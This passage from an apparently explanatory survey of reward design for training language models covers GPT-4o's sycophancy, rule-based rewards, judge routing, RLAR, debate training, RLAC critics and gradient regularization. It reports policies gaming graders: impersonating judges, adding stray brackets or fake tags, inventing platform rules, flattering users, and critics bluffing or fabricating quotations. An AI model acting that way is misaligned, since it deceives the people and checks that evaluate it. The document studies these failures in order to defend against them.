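The four responses from the first example show how that can happen. Suppose users click thumbs-up on A and C, the two unsafe responses, and never on B and D. The new term's scores are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and safety's are still 0, 1, 0 and 1. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 1 for every response, and GRPO subtracts that constant. The advantages are then the same as they would be without either term, although safety's weight has not changed. The conflict in GPT-4o was presumably only partial, but it would have weakened the restraint in the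 same way.

User feedback is still useful. As OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people may click it for a correct answer or for a pleasant one. A thumbs-up also records a reaction to a single response, before the user can find out whether the advice was good.

The update included other changes, such as new ways of using memory and more recent data. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, highlighted OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. Testing changes separately can't detect an effect that appears only when they are combined. The rewriting experiment had the same kind of interaction, but there it helped.

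*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations before the release missed the problem. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users liked it in A/B tests, in which some people get the old model and others the new one. Those tests, like the thumbs-up term, measured whether users were pleased, so a model trained to please users would be expected to pass them. The good result was therefore weak evidence that the new term was safe.

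This is OpenAI's own diagnosis, not the result of a controlled experiment. Going back to the earlier model reversed every change at once, so the rollback doesn't show which change caused the problem. An ablation would have required retraining the update without the thumbs-up term, and ideally without each of the other changes in turn. OpenAI's explanation is plausible and consistent with how combined rewards add up, but outsiders don't know how large the term's effect was.

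### Auditing separate terms

One reply to these failures is that separate terms are still easier to audit than a single overall score. If a judge gives each response only one score and the policy gets worse, the developer has to guess which quality the judge is overlooking. With separate terms, the developer can see which scores are rising and falling, and correct one term without retraining the rest.

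*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes a way to break a safety policy into simple statements that a language model can mark as true or false, such as "the response contains an apology" or "the response sounds judgmental." The method weights each statement and adds the result to the score from a helpfulness reward model. If the model being trained begins to lecture users when it refuses requests, developers can check the weight on judgmental language and change it without collecting new human preferences.

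Mu and colleagues measured how well policies avoided both unsafe answers and needless refusals. The policy trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, and one trained on human feedback scored 91.7. The result shows that detailed rules can work well, but it doesn't test the claim about auditing. Testing that claim would require giving developers a faulty reward in each form and measuring how quickly they found the fault.

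The GPT-4o case shows two limits of the reply. Developers can monitor only the qualities they score, so a list of reward terms doesn't help them detect sycophancy if sycophancy isn't on it. The list of weights can also give false reassurance when terms conflict, as in the example where the weight on safety stayed at 1 while its effect disappeared.

The share of variance from the first example would show that conflict. Adding the thumbs-up term changes safety's share from 90% to −69%, which means that responses with higher total rewards tend to be less safe. A developer can calculate these shares from the scores of a few thousand sampled responses, without training anything, and can repeat the calculation for every proposed change to the weights.

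This check takes much less compute than an ablation, but it covers only responses the policy already writes. Before training, Qwen3-4B often included images in its documents, so a sample of those documents might have given little warning that the policy would stop including images once the rule was gone. Developers would need to repeat the check as the policy changes, and still read some of the responses.

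## Combining reward models, judges and critics

A weighted sum applies every grader to every response. Developers can also give graders different jobs, for example by using one to determine when another is needed, or by having a critic look for faults before a judge evaluates the response. Each of these designs addresses a particular weakness, such as a judge's slowness or its tendency to accept confident answers, but it may not remove the policy's incentive to exploit the grader. That incentive disappears only if misleading responses no longer score higher than good ones. If they still do and the policy takes longer to find them, the design has only delayed the exploitation.

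### Consulting a judge when the reward model is unsure

A reward model is fast but often wrong about responses unlike its training data. A judge that reasons handles them better but takes much longer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, let a reward model decide most comparisons and sent those it was uncertain about to a judge, DeepSeek-R1.

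Xu and colleagues' reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, reads two responses together and predicts the difference between their scores. They chose this design because an ordinary reward model's scores include an arbitrary offset, so two equally good models can score the same response differently even when neither is uncertain. The offset doesn't affect the difference between two responses' scores.

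The uncertainty of a prediction is

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

φ is a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the pair, and the matrix Σ records how well the training data covered each part of the space of such lists. The constant λ, set to 10, controls how much unfamiliarity raises u. If φᵀΣφ is 0.01, u is 1.05, and if it is 0.1, u is 1.41. With a threshold of 1.40, only the second pair would go to the judge.

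This formula measures how unfamiliar a pair is, not how close the two responses are in quality. If people disagree about a familiar kind of pair, the predicted difference is near zero, but u stays low and the reward model's score is still used. Xu and colleagues chose this design because a judge is unlikely to settle a question on which people disagree.

The judge's verdict replaces the predicted difference with 2 for a win, 0 for a tie or −2 for a loss. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 2 means an 88% chance of being preferred. The policy writes four responses to each prompt, and the advantage of each is its average difference from the other three:

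Aᵢ = (sum of the differences between response i and the others) / 3

A single verdict from the judge can reverse the update for a response. Suppose the reward model predicts that A is ahead of B by 0.5, C by 1.0 and D by 0.3. A's advantage is the average of these margins, 0.6, so training makes A more likely. If the pair A and D is unfamiliar and the judge prefers D, −2 replaces the 0.3. The advantage becomes (0.5 + 1.0 − 2)/3 = −0.17, and training makes A less likely.

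Xu and colleagues first measured accuracy on the fixed pairs in RewardBench and compared their method with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

| Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, chosen by uncertainty | Time | Accuracy, chosen at random | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 107 s | 87.3% | 107 s |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 245 s | 87.5% | 208 s |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 540 s | 88.2% | 361 s |
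| 42.5% | 91.6% | 609 s | 89.1% | 541 s |
| All | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 92.3% | 1,113 s |

Sending the judge the least familiar 24.1% of pairs gained 3.3 of the 5.0 points available, while sending it the same number of random pairs gained 0.9. The judge took longer over unfamiliar pairs, so comparing the methods at equal numbers of calls overstates the advantage. When both methods took about 540 seconds, choosing by uncertainty still gave 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for choosing at random.

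The gains in training were much smaller. On Arena-Hard, the policy scored 24.5% before training and 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of pairs were chosen at random. The 1.7-point gain over the reward model alone took 21,363 judge calls, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. Choosing by uncertainty did better than choosing at random at all three thresholds tested, which is weak evidence that the method helps. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy with the judge on every pair, so it is unknown how much of the judge's benefit the method kept.

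Routing does not remove the incentive to exploit the reward model. If the reward model overrates a familiar kind of response, such as a long one, u stays low and the router does not send the pair to the judge. The policy can also learn to mislead the judge on the pairs it receives. Training covered only 76 batches of prompts, whereas the Llama policy that invented rules needed hundreds of steps before its scores climbed sharply. Xu and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on the judge's verdicts. This would correct some errors on unfamiliar responses, but not those the router fails to flag.

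### Choosing a grader for each request

Routing between two graders helps little if neither suits the task. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to choose a grader for each prompt from a library that began with one general reward model. If no grader in the library fits, GPT-5 can search Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for a specialised reward model, or write a program that checks answers directly. The system tests each new grader before adding it to the library.

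Feng and colleagues trained two policies on about 11,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming, translation and chat. The scores below average nine tests.

| Grader | Llama 3.1 8B, score | Llama 3.1 8B, response length | Qwen3-8B, score | Qwen3-8B, response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 37.8 | 153 | 29.1 | 1,064 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 23.5 | 147 | 29.3 | 845 |
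| Graders chosen by people for each task | 33.6 | 77 | 44.4 | 693 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 203 | 45.9 | 1,462 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 142 | 47.2 | 986 |

RLAR has the highest average for both policies, but its lead over GPT-5 as judge is fragile. With Qwen3-8B, more than half of the 1.3-point lead comes from solving one more problem on each of two 30-problem competition tests. GPT-5 also ran RLAR, served as the rival judge and evaluated the chat and translation results, where the policy trained with GPT-5 as judge usually scored higher. RLAR's advantage was mainly on tests that programs score, so bias in GPT-5's evaluations does not explain it.

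Feng and colleagues report that an 80-step run with GPT-5 as judge used about 120 million input and output tokens from paid models and 288 GPU-hours, while RLAR used 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours. RLAR probably used less because small reward models and programs did most of the scoring.

The paper also claims that RLAR resists "format hacking". After training with any of three reward models, Qwen3-8B scored 0% on GSM8K, which required a row of hash marks before the final answer. The policies had learned to put every answer in a box, as another mathematics test required. On that test, they scored 35.8%, 67.0% and 72.6%, up from 19.8%, and two of them beat the RLAR policy's 59.8%. The policies could therefore still do mathematics, and they failed GSM8K because the reward models did not account for its formatting instruction. This is a real failure, but it is closer to a missing reward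 term than to a policy deceiving its grader.

Formatting may also inflate RLAR's gains. Qwen3-8B started at 32% on GSM8K, although Whitehouse and colleagues measured 57.7% for the same model on much harder competition problems. Part of the model's rise to 94% after training with RLAR may come from learning to write the answer in the expected place.

The evidence on length is more convincing. Policies trained with GPT-5 as judge wrote responses 43% and 48% longer than the RLAR policies did. But shorter responses are not always better. Training with the graders that people chose halved the Llama policy's response length and lowered its average score.

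Whether RLAR removes the incentive to mislead depends on the task. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one gives no reward for persuasive reasoning, although a policy may still pass incomplete software tests with faulty code. For chat, RLAR uses ordinary reward models and inherits their weaknesses. GPT-5 also relies on the models' published descriptions to select them, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system vulnerable to exaggerated claims of quality.

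### An opponent for the policy

A developer may have no program to check answers, and a judge that is less capable than the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tried to help such a judge by adding a critic. The policy, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a mathematics problem. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, then argues that the solution is wrong. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct.

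One policy writes both a solution and a critique of it, and a judge votes eight times on whether to accept the solution. If six votes accept it, the policy earns 0.75 for the solution and 0.25 for the critique, so any reward the solver loses goes to the critic. Training updates the policy in both roles but leaves the judge unchanged. After training, developers drop the critic and keep only the policy's solutions.

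A made-up example shows how a critic can change what the policy learns.

| | Reward for a correct solution | Reward for a wrong but persuasive one |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Judge with a critic that exposes the error | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Judge with a critic that always wins | 0 | 0 |

Training with the judge alone favours the wrong solution. Adding a useful critic makes training favour the correct one, even though the correct solution also loses some votes. If the critic can win every time, both solutions get the same reward, so training doesn't favour the correct one.

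Kenton and colleagues used competition-style problems with known answers, which they withheld from training except in one comparison run. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when the reward was whether the answer was correct. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

of the gap between the judge and the true answers. This percentage is less certain than it looks, because the 77.3% comes from a single run. If another run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share recovered would have been 37% or 57%. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak of the two methods without answers, but warns that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

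After the peak, the reward in the judge-only run kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% through training, about 90% of the policy's solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, this behaviour did not appear and accuracy stayed near its peak. Stability is worth more than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers to check against could not have known when to stop the judge-only run.

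Some of that stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Both changes would also slow the discovery of exploits. A judge-only run with the same learning rate and the same number of solutions would show how much the critic contributed.

Other changes to the judge-only setup did not help. The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it graded each one separately. Asking for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline faster. Debate with a critic that was not trained alongside the policy was no better than the judge alone, which suggests that the critic must adapt as the policy finds new exploits.

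### Limits on the critic

Early debate runs failed because the critic learned to exploit the judge. Its critiques grew much longer, it began to win on almost every problem, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to accept longer critiques, and the critic has an advantage because it goes second and can adapt its argument to the solution.

Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted reward in proportion to any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. Training was stable and peak accuracy was similar at all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

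The limit has a drawback that these experiments do not measure. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake in a long proof, and a judge that doesn't understand the objection may accept the wrong answer. A developer would have to find a limit long enough for honest explanations but too short for the critic to overwhelm the judge, and for some tasks there may be no such limit.

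The limit did not make the critic honest. Its usual instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. It pointed out real gaps but also raised trivial ambiguities and used bold text and capital letters for emphasis. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that developers can largely tolerate this because they discard the critic after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who must make the best case regardless of guilt. Their argument works only while the judge can tell good objections from bad ones.

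That ability declined with a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the policy reply to the critique made the judge's verdicts more accurate and brought the policy's accuracy close to that of debate with the normal judge. However, this required a third piece of text for every problem, and the policy too began using capital letters and accusations in its replies.

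A further experiment suggests that the critic bluffs because it can often tell whether a solution is correct but has difficulty convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to say whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

Debate thus reduces the incentive to mislead but does not remove it. An exploit still earns reward if the critic fails to expose it, and the critic has its own incentive to exploit the same judge. In similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, the policy's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. Mathematics may also be a favourable case for debate, because an objection about arithmetic is easier to check than one about whether an essay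 is insightful.

### Objections that an outside source can check

A critic has less incentive to mislead if something other than a persuadable judge decides whether it is right. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to pick the claim in a response that was most likely to be false, and an external checker tested that claim. For short biographies, the checker was FactScore, which compares claims with Wikipedia. For programs, the critic proposed a test case. The critic earned 1 and the policy 0 if the response failed the check, and the rewards were reversed if it passed.

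The method addresses the cost of checking everything. A response is fully correct only if every claim passes, so multiplying the results (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) gives the same answer as taking the lowest:

R(c₁) · R(c₂) · … · R(cₙ) = min R(c)

Suppose a biography makes 20 true claims and one false one. The product is 0, and a critic that goes straight to the false claim finds this with one check instead of 21. The training objective is therefore

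max over policies, min over critics, of E[R(x, y, c)]

where c is the claim the critic chooses. The policy tries to write responses that pass, and the critic looks for claims that fail. The two objectives match only if the critic always finds a false claim when one exists. A real critic misses some, and the policy then earns full reward for a flawed response.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write eight-sentence biographies and tested it on 50 people who were not in the training set.

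| Training reward | True claims per biography | False claims per biography | Share of claims that are true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| One claim chosen by the critic | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

Training with the critic reduced the number of FactScore checks by a factor of 5.7, and the resulting policy had the highest share of true claims. However, it wrote slightly fewer true claims than the policy trained with FactScore checks on every claim. The reduction doesn't account for the compute needed to train and run the critic. FactScore supplied both the training reward and the final scores, so any error it makes consistently would go unnoticed.

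The gain on programming benchmarks was small. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 55.1 before training, 55.9 after training with rewards from a fixed set of tests, and 56.6 after training with the critic, even though the critic's run used only about 2,000 of the roughly 22,000 training problems.

The critic has to keep training because the policy learns what a frozen critic usually tests for. In a smaller biography experiment, a policy trained against a frozen critic soon passed 81% of the critic's challenges, compared with about 60% when the critic kept training. A slightly higher share of its claims were true (82.5% against 81.7%), but partly because it said less, with 17.8 true claims per biography instead of 21.6. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%.

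The checker matters even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones, the share of true claims fell to 60.7%, below the starting policy's 61.9%.

Of the combinations described so far, this method comes closest to removing the incentive to persuade. The critic gets no reward for a false objection, however emphatic, and a confident tone does not help the policy when its program fails a test. The policy can still gain reward through errors in the checker or by leaving out claims that are hard to verify. The method also needs a reliable checker, which developers lack for much of the writing and advice they would want a judge to grade.

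### Changing the optimiser

A developer can also keep the grader unchanged and change how the policy learns from it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is based on the idea that exploits are often fragile. For example, a judge might give two wrong answers scores of 1 and 5 when they differ only by a few stray brackets. Their real quality is almost the same, so at least one score must be badly wrong. A policy whose reward depends on such a gap in scores would lose much of that reward after a small change in its parameters.

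The method therefore subtracts a penalty for sensitivity from the average score J:

maximise J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

The gradient ∇J measures how quickly the score changes as the parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the optimiser calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, calculates it again and compares the two. It uses the same responses for both calculations, so the penalty adds little time. In one mathematics experiment, an update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

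In another experiment, Qwen2.5 policies trained on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answers. Without a safeguard, the smaller policy learned to add brackets and made-up web-page tags that confused the judge. The table shows true accuracy after training.

| Safeguard | 0.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rule | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
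| None | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

The gradient penalty gave the best result in every column. But both policies still did much worse with the judge than with a rule that checked the answer, so the penalty did not make up for all of the judge's errors. The results on general instructions are weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the reward model's training pairs and evaluated the policies.

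A rise in the size of the gradient may also serve as a warning. In the runs without a safeguard, it occurred at about the time the policy began to exploit the judge, and a developer can detect it without knowing the correct answers.

The penalty does not change the scores, so a misleading response scores as high as before. It makes fragile exploits harder to reach and keep, but does not protect against exploits that work reliably across many small variations. The paper acknowledges that the penalty could even favour such exploits, in which case a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. The invented platform rules may be an example, since they fooled gpt-oss-120b on many different requests.
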